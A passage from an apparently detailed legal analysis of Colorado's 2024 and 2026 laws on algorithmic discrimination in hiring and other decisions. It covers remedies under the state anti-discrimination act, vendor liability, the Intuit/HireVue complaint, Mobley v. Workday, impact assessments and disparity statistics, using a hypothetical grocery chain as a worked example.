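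In the warehouse example, the software passed 28 of 200 men and 12 of 200 women. The women's rate is 43% of the men's, well below the 80% that serves as a warning sign under federal guidelines from 1978. Courts also ask whether chance could explain a gap. The software passed 10% of all applicants, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.03. The difference of 0.08 is about 2.7 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. This is good evidence for the first step, but an applicant who has only her own rejection email can't do the calculation, because it requires the sex and result of all 400 applicants.

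Disparate-impact claims are well supported in employment, since CADA's section on remedies refers to practices that are unlawful "solely because of" disparate impact. In housing, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted such claims under the federal Fair Housing Act in 2015, and a Colorado court would probably read the similar state provisions the same way. State housing law also protects some people whom employment law does not. The Colorado Revised Statutes (2025) define a protected "source of income" to include rental payments from government assistance, so a tenant could have a claim if screening software rejected her for paying with a housing voucher.

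Coverage of lending is less certain because CADA has no separate part on credit. Its housing provisions reach loans for buying or repairing a home, but someone who wants a car loan would have to argue that the lender is a public accommodation, and the ban on discrimination in public accommodations fits deliberate refusals better than neutral credit scores. Otherwise, the borrower depends mainly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lower courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under that law, but its text does not mention them and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The 2024 act applied a single duty to all of these fields, so the argument that it was redundant is weakest for consumer credit.

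### From a rejection to a remedy

A rejected applicant must file a charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Division, the state agency that investigates discrimination, before she can take a CADA employment claim to court. She has 300 days to file. Under the Colorado Civil Rights Commission's 2020 rules, the 300 days start when she receives notice of the rejection, which may be long before she has any reason to suspect the software.

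The attorney general and the Commission can also file charges, so the state does not have to wait for a victim who understands what happened. The Division can ask the chain for documents, and if the chain refuses, the Division may presume they would have hurt the chain's case. Both sides can examine the evidence in the investigative file, except for confidential and privileged material. If the Division finds probable cause, it orders the parties into mediation. If it finds none, the applicant has 90 days to sue. She can also ask for permission to sue once 180 days have passed.

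Her remedies depend on whether she proves intentional discrimination or disparate impact. Under section 24-34-405 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a court can order the chain to hire her and pay her lost wages, minus what she earned or could have earned elsewhere. It can also award attorney fees. If the discrimination was intentional, she can seek compensation for emotional distress and, if the chain acted with malice or reckless indifference, punitive damages. Neither is available for disparate impact alone, so a company risks larger damages when a manager discriminates intentionally than when untested software has a disparate impact.

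CADA's one reward for prevention is that an employer avoids punitive damages if it shows good-faith efforts to comply and to prevent discrimination. But punitive damages require intentional discrimination, so this gives the chain little reason to test a score that nobody meant to be biased.

House Bill 25-1239, which Polis signed in 2025, improved remedies for housing claimants but gave job applicants nothing similar. According to Colorado House Democrats' *Governor Signs Legislation to Strengthen the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act* (2025), victims of discrimination in housing or public accommodations can recover attorney fees and either their actual losses, up to $50,000 for non-economic harm, or a fixed $5,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps a rejected tenant who cannot show her losses.

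### Who pays when software discriminates

Section 1707 of the 2026 act governs how developers and deployers share liability under these state laws. It says either "may be held liable" in a discrimination case over a decision materially influenced by covered ADMT. Naming vendors expressly helps plaintiffs, but the section probably does not create a new kind of claim, because it repeatedly refers to violations of "existing law" and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. The applicant would still need to show that the vendor violated a provision of CADA, most likely the one on aiding and abetting.

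A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, so a developer whose contract mentions only hiring can still be liable for layoffs if its website advertises the software for choosing whom to lay off. If the deployer decided on its own to use the software for layoffs, the deployer alone is responsible.

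If both are responsible, the court divides fault between them. Suppose the Denver applicant proves that she would have had the warehouse job without the deduction for employment gaps, and the court awards her $100,000 in lost pay. The vendor built the deduction, but it told the chain about the problem and offered a free fix. If the court assigns 60% of the fault to the chain and 40% to the vendor, the chain owes $60,000 and the vendor owes $40,000.

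If one defendant is bankrupt, the plaintiff's recovery depends on whether liability is joint and several, meaning the plaintiff can collect the full award from any defendant.

| Who can pay | She collects if each owes only its share | She collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the chain | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the vendor | $40,000 | $100,000 |

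The 2026 act leaves this choice to other law. Its heading includes the words "no joint and several liability", but the text only rules out creating such liability beyond what existing law permits. Colorado largely abolished joint and several liability for injuries to people and property in 1986. If the 1986 statute covers discrimination claims, which is uncertain, the middle column applies and the applicant bears the loss when a small software company fails.

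The $40,000 raises another problem because CADA's remedies section directs "the employer, employment agency, or labor organization responsible" to pay back pay, and a vendor may be none of these. A court could treat the vendor as an employment agency or order it to pay as part of other equitable relief. It could instead conclude that the chain owes all the back pay, and the division of fault would then have little effect in a disparate-impact case. The legislature did not address the conflict.

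The act also limits indemnity clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. Software vendors often want these from customers. Under section 1707(7), a clause that made the chain reimburse the vendor's $40,000 would be void, and so would one that made the vendor cover the chain's $60,000. Each has to pay for its own conduct, although it can insure against that cost. The vendor could still enforce an indemnity clause against the chain over a use that the vendor did not intend, document, market or contract for, provided it gave the chain the documents that the act requires. The vendor would not be liable for that use anyway, so the exception probably matters most for its legal fees.

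These rules cover only state discrimination law. If the applicant sues the chain under federal employment law, the chain may have to pay the full amount. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer in that position has no right to make others contribute. An indemnity clause for federal liability appears to remain valid, and a well-advised vendor will probably rewrite its contracts with this in mind.

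Finally, complying with the 2026 act is no defense to a discrimination claim. The chain can send every required notice on time and still lose the case. The 2024 act was nearly the same on this point, because its presumption of reasonable care did not apply in private lawsuits.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Colorado already has a test case for how existing law handles such software. On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman, with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), HR Dive reported. D.K. had worked several tax seasons for the software company Intuit and applied for a promotion in 2024. Intuit had her record a video interview on a platform from HireVue, which sells hiring assessments.

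The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that HireVue's system transcribes speech and then scores the transcript. It cites research in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The ACLU infers that D.K. probably received a lower score, but it had no test of HireVue's own system on deaf speakers and had not seen her score or transcript. HireVue's chief executive told reporters that Intuit had not used the company's AI assessment in this interview.

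D.K. knew far more about the software than most applicants. In her first year at Intuit, she had learned that a different program misinterpreted her accent and reported that she was departing from her scripts. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team about HireVue. When Intuit invited her to the interview on 21 June 2024, she knew that it would use HireVue and that parts of HireVue lacked subtitles. She asked for human captioning, and Intuit told her to switch on HireVue's subtitles. According to the complaint, there was no such option, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions.

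She learned very little after that. She received an automated rejection on 13 August and, on 25 September, an email advising her to "practice active listening", which she believed HireVue's analysis had generated. She asked for her personnel file on 31 October, but had received only a few documents by the time the ACLU filed, 218 days after the rejection. An outside applicant would have received only the rejection and perhaps the advice, and might never have connected either to speech recognition.

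D.K.'s claim about captions does not depend on the AI, because employers have to provide reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, and she knew what she had asked for and what she got. Her claim about scoring is much weaker without the company's records. Under the 2026 act, Intuit would have had 30 days to tell her what role any covered ADMT played in the decision, which might have settled the disagreement with HireVue by mid-September. But if Intuit had sent nothing, she could not have known whether it had used no covered ADMT or was breaking the law.

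There were no public reports of an outcome by early December 2026, but that is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the Civil Rights Commission's rules generally keep charges, investigations and settlement efforts confidential.

### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

The leading American case on hiring software is in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, which made him suspect that software had screened him out, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide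 whom to reject.

Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court also dismissed a California-law claim that Workday aided and abetted discrimination. A vendor in Colorado would surely cite that dismissal, although the Travelers decision gives Colorado plaintiffs a better starting point.

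On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* quotes her as writing that their claims would "rise and fall together". Workday then argued that federal age law gives applicants no disparate-impact claim and cited two federal appeals courts that agree, HR Dive reported. Lin let the claim continue and in July 2026 refused to permit an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If an appeals court later sides with Workday, years of work on the age claim may be wasted.

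On 22 June 2026, Lin also kept the claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The ruling may help applicants outside California, including some in Colorado, whose rejections came from software built in California.

Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the results. On 29 May 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday could mention its bias testing in a public fact sheet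 without losing the privilege.

The plaintiffs also wanted data on the people who had applied through Workday's software. The judge refused because employers own that data under Workday's contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and the judge urged everyone to resolve the issue together. The plaintiffs obtained reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring.

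In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored the vast majority of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained does not include it. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

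That last comparison proves little, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or get rejected. A better test is whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants is wider where the features are on, but the plaintiffs lack the data to check this. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She could end the group claims, leaving only individual ones, even if no one has found out whether the software discriminates.

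The privilege ruling also weakens the claim that the duty of care was redundant. The 2024 act required developers to document for their customers how they had tested for discrimination. These documents serve a business and regulatory purpose, so a court would have been less likely to treat them as privileged legal advice. A plaintiff could not have sued under the 2024 act, but she might have used the documents to prove a claim under CADA.

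### The federal retreat on disparate impact

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley against Workday's first motions, relying on its guidance about AI and disparate impact. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In response, the EEOC closed its pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money.

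None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue over it, as Mobley has. But they have lost an investigator that could demand an employer's records at no cost to them. CADA's section on remedies follows federal standards that come from "judicial interpretation", so a change in an agency's position does not alter Colorado law, although a Supreme Court decision could. The Justice Department's constitutional argument against the 2024 act would also threaten state disparate-impact law if it succeeded.

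More of the work now falls to the Colorado Civil Rights Division, which has long cooperated with federal agencies. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Colorado Civil Rights Annual Report* names the EEOC and the federal housing department as partners. The legislature has tried to preserve some of the evidence through House Bill 26-1207. According to Capitol Releases, the bill requires employers with more than 100 staff to report the race, sex and job categories of their workforce to the state from July 2027, even if the federal government drops the same requirement. These reports cover only the people a company employs, so they can raise suspicion about the grocery chain's hiring but contain nothing about the 360 applicants whose forms the recruiter never opened.

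### Suing after the harm and preventing it

A rejected applicant who sues under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA) can win a job and her lost wages. The 2024 act gave her no right to sue for either. She can also file a CADA charge without the attorney general's cooperation, so she could have filed one during the months when he could not enforce the 2024 act. A disparate impact claim can succeed even if the employer took reasonable care.

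A discrimination claim requires someone who can prove that there was a disparity and a victim, so a vendor that never tests its model may face no claim for years, even if the model is biased. The 2024 act's duty of reasonable care would have applied to that vendor from its first sale.

Each applicant's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose the warehouse job pays $45,000 a year and the recruiter hires one of the 40 people whose applications he reads. A woman whom the software wrongly excluded has lost, on average, a 1 in 40 chance of the job, worth about $1,125 in first-year pay. Few lawyers would hire a statistician for that, even if they might recover attorney fees. The total harm can still be large, because the same model may exclude thousands of women from jobs at hundreds of employers.

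Class actions exist for this situation, so the March 2027 hearing matters beyond Workday. But they also depend on the plaintiffs' lawyers, and in January 2026 Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could represent a class, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported.

Fear of lawsuits leads some companies to test for discrimination, as Workday did under its lawyers' direction. But a company that expects lawsuits and has no duty to test has reason to keep the results confidential or avoid producing them. The 2024 act gave vendors a reason to test and to share their findings with the employers that could act on them. CADA makes the discrimination illegal but does not replace that incentive.

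## Risk management programs and reports to the attorney general

Section 1703(2) of the 2024 act required deployers to run a risk management program for as long as they used a high-risk system. The program had to name the principles, processes and staff that the deployer used to "identify, document, and mitigate" known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the deployer had to review and update it regularly. One program could cover several systems. The 2026 act does not require a risk management program.

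The 2024 act left the details of the program to the deployer, but the program had to be reasonable given the deployer's size and complexity, the uses of its systems, and the amount and sensitivity of the data they processed. A national landlord that screened a million tenants would have needed a more elaborate program than a grocery chain hiring for a warehouse.

### The NIST and ISO frameworks

Whether a program was reasonable also depended on published guidance, and the act named two documents. The AI Risk Management Framework is a free, voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the U.S. Commerce Department. It groups the work under four headings: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system is used and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how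 an organization manages its AI systems. It calls for a written policy, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. A deployer could instead use another recognized framework that was at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general designated.

The act required only that a program be reasonable "considering" this guidance, so a deployer did not have to follow either document exactly. Neither document sets a maximum gap between groups. The grocery chain could have followed both and would still have had to decide for itself what to do about software that passed 14% of men and 6% of women.

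The act also referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, which gave a federal agency some influence over a Colorado standard. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them might have changed little under the act, because it listed alternatives to the framework and its own definition of discrimination stayed the same.

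### How the grocery chain could have complied

Suppose the chain decides to license the hiring software and puts its personnel director in charge of the program, with authority to switch the software off. She asks the vendor for the documents that section 1702(2) required it to supply, including a summary of the training data, a description of the known risks, and an account of how the vendor tested for discrimination. She then writes down which jobs the chain will use the software for and which applicants it might disadvantage. The deduction for employment gaps is an obvious concern.

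Before any recruiter relies on the scores, the chain tests the software on last year's applications. Many employers ask applicants for their sex and race on a voluntary form, so the chain can compare the results for those who answered. It finds the gap between men and women, and the vendor traces most of it to the deduction. The chain has the deduction switched off and repeats the test. The director records the results, what she changed and why.

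After that the chain repeats the comparison every few months and whenever the vendor updates the software. It completes an impact assessment at least once a year and posts a statement about its systems on its website. The act did not specify most of these steps, and a chain with fewer applicants could reasonably have tested less often. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but finding the cause of a gap is harder, and the chain would have depended on the vendor for that.

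### Deployers with fewer than 50 employees

Section 1703(6) excused some small deployers from the program, the impact assessments and the website statement. To qualify, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, so a restaurant with 80 half-time workers would have counted as having 40. It could not train the system on its own data, and it could use the system only in ways the developer had disclosed. If the developer had given it an impact assessment similar to the one the act required, it had to make that assessment available to consumers. It had to meet these conditions the whole time it used the system, so it would have lost the exemption as soon as it outgrew the employee limit.

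The exemption had two drafting problems. One condition required that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, this would have excluded software that stops learning before it goes on sale. The legislature presumably meant that a system that kept learning could not learn from the deployer's data. The act also referred to "any" impact assessment the developer had provided, which most naturally means that a deployer who received none had nothing to share. Lords paraphrases this as "an impact assessment" in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under that wording, the exemption would have depended on whether the developer had written one.

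Exempt deployers still had to notify applicants and report discrimination to the attorney general. They were probably also presumed to have used reasonable care even without a risk management program, because they were not required to have one.

The 2026 act has no exemption based on size. A bakery with ten employees that uses covered ADMT to screen applicants must send the same notices as the grocery chain. It must also keep records for three years, which the 2024 act would not have required if the bakery had qualified for its exemption.

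### The defense for businesses that fixed their own violations

A business that violated the 2024 act could escape liability by proving an affirmative defense. It had to show that it discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or an internal review, and that it then cured it. It also had to show that it was "otherwise in compliance" with a recognized framework.

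That last condition was stricter than the one for the program. A program could be reasonable in light of either the NIST framework or the ISO standard, but the defense required compliance with both, unless the business followed an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had designated. A business that had built its program around the NIST framework alone might have had no defense. It would also have struggled to prove compliance with voluntary guidance that doesn't define what counts as complying. The attorney general never clarified this by rule.

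### What the state and the public would have learned

A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. A developer had to report on weaker evidence, and to notify every deployer it knew of as well as the attorney general. Its deadline was 90 days after it received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer, or after its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so.

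The warning to other deployers could have been especially useful, because one vendor may supply hundreds of employers. If the grocery chain had told the vendor that the deduction discriminated against women, the vendor would have had to warn its other customers, who could then have switched the deduction off. But the act required the chain to tell only the attorney general, not the vendor. The attorney general had no duty to pass the information on, and nobody had to tell the applicants.

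The chain would also have had good reason to avoid reaching a firm conclusion. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful, so sending a notice would have come close to admitting to breaking the law, and the act offered no immunity in return. A cautious chain might have recorded the gap as a disparity under review and never decided whether it was unlawful. Developers had less room to do this because they had to report even likely discrimination.

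The 2024 act let the attorney general demand a deployer's risk management policy, impact assessments and related records, or a developer's documentation, even if he had not received a notice of discrimination and did not suspect a violation. The business had 90 days to hand them over. The act exempted these documents from the state's open records law and preserved attorney-client privilege in them. It did not expressly protect notices of discrimination in the same way, which made them riskier to send.

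Under the 2026 act, the attorney general will have to rely on his general powers under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. To use them, he usually needs reasonable cause to believe that a business has broken the law, which is hard to establish when nobody has to report anything.

The public would have received only a summary. The act required developers and non-exempt deployers to state on their websites, or in a public inventory if they were developers, which types of high-risk systems they sold or used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers also had to describe in detail the information they collected. An applicant could have learned that the grocery chain scored applications, but probably not whose software it used, because the act required companies to disclose only the "types" of systems.

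### Documentation and records under the 2026 act

From 2027, information about a system's risks will mostly go from developers to their customers, the deployers. Section 1702 of the 2026 act requires developers to describe a product's intended uses, its known harmful uses, its known risks and limits, and the categories of data they trained it on, as far as they know them. They must also give instructions for using and monitoring the product and for human review. When they materially update the product or change its stated limits, they must tell deployers within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them.

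The attorney general's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would make these documents more useful. Developers would have to say which kinds of decisions a product is not meant for and whether its training data included sensitive or biometric data. A developer that withheld information would have to cite its legal authority for doing so, and one that claimed a trade secret would still have to provide enough information to satisfy the act. A company that built its product on another developer's covered system would have to make reasonable efforts to get that developer's documents and pass them on to its own customers.

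The August draft also says that a developer "should" explain how to monitor the product, including, where appropriate, by collecting and analyzing aggregate data. The grocery chain would need that kind of analysis to find the gap between men and women. But "should" is weaker than the "must" that the draft uses elsewhere, and neither the act nor the draft requires the chain to follow the instructions. The chain could ignore a warning about employment gaps without violating the 2026 act, but it would be taking a risk under existing discrimination law, where the warning would be evidence that it knew of the problem.

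SB 26-189 requires developers to keep records for at least three years after creating them, and deployers to keep records for at least three years after making the decision. The 2024 act required deployers to keep impact assessments until three years after they last used the system. A vendor that creates a document in early 2027 can now discard it in early 2030, even if employers still use the same version of its software.

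Deployers must keep records for three years, which is longer than the 300 days a rejected applicant has to file a discrimination charge, but the records may not help her much. A deployer must keep what is reasonably necessary to show that it complied with the act, which could include software versions and copies of its notices. The August draft adds details of any human review, such as who conducted it and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. The act does not require deployers to check for discrimination, so they do not have to create any record that compares men with women.

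### Penalties and the chance to fix a violation

The civil penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, as under the 2024 act, according to Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). The Colorado Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer involved. If the chain failed to send the required disclosure to all 360 applicants whose forms the recruiter never opened, the maximum penalty would be 360 × $20,000 = $7.2 million. A court would be very unlikely to impose that for a first offense, and the chain could probably avoid a penalty altogether.

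Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a business can cure a violation, he must send it a notice of violation and give it 60 days to do so before he takes action. The chain could avoid a lawsuit by sending 360 late disclosures, even though someone else would have had the warehouse job for months.

The attorney general can skip the 60-day cure period if a business violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The act does not define "repeatedly", so it is unclear whether a software fault that blocked all 360 emails would be one violation or many. Crenshaw asked the department on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to specify that these exceptions cover systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. That seems sensible for a single fault, but a business that ignores the same fault for a year should not get another 60 days to fix it.

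The 2024 defense was hard to qualify for, but it rewarded businesses that found their own violations. The cure period creates a different incentive because it is available even to a business that never checked for violations and learned of one from the attorney general.

The attorney general's stated focus on "egregious and intentional violations" reinforces this, because those are largely the violations he can pursue without offering a chance to cure them. A careless business is therefore unlikely to attract his attention, and if it does, it will usually get a chance to fix the violation. This could soon change, because Phil Weiser cannot serve a third consecutive term and his successor, who takes over in January 2027, can set other priorities.

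### Money for enforcement

The 2026 act provides $46,190 for 0.4 of an assistant attorney general's post for one budget year, to consult interested groups and write rules. An earlier estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, but the Department of Law then lowered its workload estimate, according to the Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026).

The estimate includes no new money from July 2027 onward. Legislative Council Staff expected the department to review complaints under the act alongside its other deceptive-practice complaints and to investigate as resources allowed. This approach depends on people complaining, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

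The fiscal note for the 2024 act provided no resources for any state agency. The attorney general's office would have had no extra staff to follow up the reports of discrimination that the act required, so it might have missed some of them.

From January 2028 the attorney general must give the legislature yearly figures on enforcement: the cases he filed and completed, the cure periods he offered, the cure periods businesses failed to meet, and the violations he thought businesses could not cure. The reports need not cover whether hiring software in Colorado disadvantages anyone. The reporting requirement is in the same subsection as the cure period, and the whole subsection expires on 1 January 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports.

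### Whether the programs were worth their cost

Businesses criticized the 2024 act's broad risk management duties, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes. State agencies provide some evidence of what those duties might have cost. Colorado's Judicial Department asked for seven full-time posts because it believed the act covered its probation case management system, which assigns people on probation a risk score. It received half a post, according to the *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), and by September 2025 no other agency had received dedicated funding to comply.

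The difference between seven posts and half a post reflects uncertainty more than cost, because agencies disagreed about which systems the act covered. In 2024, legislative analysts assumed it covered none of the state's existing systems. Software companies then added generative AI to ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to catalog and assess them. Private companies probably faced similar work.

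Preventing a little discrimination would have been enough to justify a program with a moderate cost. Suppose the grocery chain spends $40,000 a year on one (an invented figure), and that the deduction for employment gaps explains the whole difference between men and women and has no good justification. Without the deduction, women would have received 20 of the 40 places instead of 12. At about $1,125 for each lost chance of the job, the eight excluded women lost $9,000 in total. The program would therefore cover its cost if it prevented the same error in five such vacancies a year.

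This calculation counts only the women's losses. Eight men gained the same chance, so someone who cared only about total pay would find no net loss unless the software also chose worse workers. Discrimination law does not let the men's gains offset the women's losses. But a company that fills one warehouse job a year could reasonably say that $40,000 is too much, and with 60 staff it would not have qualified for the exemption.

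The cost argument is weaker for vendors, because one vendor's test can benefit all its customers. The 2026 act keeps part of the warning those customers would have received under the 2024 act, but sets no 90-day deadline and does not require vendors to test their products or tell the attorney general about risks. Lawmakers could have exempted more employers from running risk management programs while still requiring vendors to test their products and report what they found. That would have addressed much of the cost objection and kept the most useful warnings.

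The attorney general's new rules will also cost businesses money. Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of that cost by late October. The Colorado Attorney General's office points out that anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days after proposed rules appear in the state's official register.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* still require covered businesses to assess and document certain foreseeable risks before profiling people, even if a human reviews the result. A large landlord that scores prospective tenants may have to do this. The warehouse applicant is not covered, because the privacy act does not count job applicants as consumers. The 2026 act lifts that exclusion only for the right to correct personal data.

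### Insurers

Colorado still requires many insurers to run risk programs under a 2021 law, section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. The law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, or algorithms that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other traits. The state's insurance commissioner must write rules that make insurers explain what outside data they use and how. Insurers must also maintain a risk management framework to detect unfair discrimination, report the results and any corrective steps, and have an officer attest that the framework is in place. The commissioner's rules covered life insurers first, in 2023, and were due to reach private auto and health insurance in 2025.

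An insurer subject to this law counts as complying with the 2026 act in its insurance business, but not in hiring. The 2024 act had a similar exception that also covered developers of AI systems for insurers. The 2026 exception does not mention those developers, so a company that sells pricing software to insurers probably has to supply the new documentation.

Insurers are easier to supervise than employers because they are fewer, already hold state licenses and employ actuaries who are used to testing models. Those differences are a good reason not to require the same program of every grocery chain, but a weaker reason to exempt a vendor whose hiring software scores applicants for hundreds of employers, since the vendor also has the expertise to test its product.

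## Impact assessments

Section 1703(3) of the 2024 act required deployers to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system. The assessment was a written account of what the system did, whom it might harm and what the deployer had done to reduce the risk. A separate clause required deployers to review every system for discrimination at least once a year. The 2026 act contains neither duty. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, describes the bill as shifting from "broad governance and impact assessments" toward disclosure, correction and human review.

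### What an assessment had to contain

The Colorado General Assembly listed seven subjects in section 1703(3)(b). A deployer had to cover each one as far as it reasonably knew or could obtain the information. The grocery chain might have worked through the list like this:

| Required content | What the chain might have written |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits | The software ranks warehouse applicants so that a recruiter can read 40 applications instead of 400. |
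| 2. Any known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, their nature, and the steps taken to reduce them | The deduction for employment gaps may disadvantage women. The vendor has switched it off. |
| 3. Categories of data the system processes, and its outputs | Work history, qualifications and lifting test results go in. A score comes out. |
| 4. Categories of data the deployer used to customize the system, if any | Performance ratings of current warehouse staff. |
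| 5. Any metrics used to evaluate performance and known limitations | How well the scores predicted which new workers stayed for a year. |
| 6. Transparency measures, including any that tell people the system is in use | A notice on the application form. |
| 7. Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | The personnel director compares results every few months, and recruiters can open any application. |

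Only the second item mentions discrimination. The fifth covered "any metrics used", so a chain that had measured nothing could truthfully have listed nothing. That was a gap, because a tool can be useless without favoring any group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competency in English. A basic accuracy check would expose a fault like that, but comparing men's scores with women's might not.

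The chain would have needed the vendor's help with much of this. Section 1702(3) required developers to supply the necessary information as far as feasible, for example through model cards, which are short documents describing a model's uses, data and test results. Developers could still withhold trade secrets.

A deployer could hire someone else to write the assessment, and one assessment could cover several comparable systems. A deployer could also reuse an assessment written to comply with another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one the 2024 act required.

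### When assessments were due

The 2024 act required a deployer to complete an impact assessment when it deployed a system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. It did not expressly require the deployer to finish the first assessment before scoring real applicants, and a modified version could have scored applicants for almost three months before anyone assessed it.

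A modification required another impact assessment only if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer therefore had to make some judgment about the risk before it knew whether it had to do an assessment. Changes from the software's continued learning did not count if the deployer had planned for them in its initial assessment and the technical documentation included them.

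After a modification, the deployer also had to explain in the assessment how far its use matched the developer's intended uses. But using unchanged software for a new purpose probably did not trigger an assessment. If the chain had started using its hiring scores to choose whom to lay off, it could have waited until the next annual assessment to cover the change, although its duty of care would have applied immediately.

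### The annual review

The act described the annual review in a single sentence, but the review was probably more demanding than the impact assessment. A deployer had to review each system "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The chain could have written most of an impact assessment from the vendor's documents. The review concerned actual results, which a company probably could not have checked without comparing outcomes for different groups.

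A court would more likely have read "ensure" as stating the purpose of the review than as requiring a guarantee, its literal meaning, because the duty of care required only reasonable steps. The act did not specify what a review should include or clearly require a written record. The review was also not on the list of documents the attorney general could demand.

The 2024 act did not require deployers to publish their impact assessments or hire an outside auditor, and it did not prescribe a statistical test or a maximum gap between groups.

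Some other governments have gone further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Canada's federal government sorts its automated systems into four levels by the harm they could do, with requirements rising to peer review, publication and human involvement at the top level. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies and companies that score people for credit or insurance, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

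### What 1,000 applications can show

Suppose the grocery chain uses the software for all its hiring and examines the results after a year. The software has scored 500 white and 500 Latino applicants. It passed 150 of the white applicants (30%) and 90 of the Latino applicants (18%), and the chain rejected the other 760.

The simplest comparison is the ratio of the two rates, 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60. This is well below 0.80, the threshold for concern under the four-fifths guideline in the 1978 federal guidelines. The chain would have had to pass 30 more Latino applicants to reach 0.80, and 60 more to make the two rates equal. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

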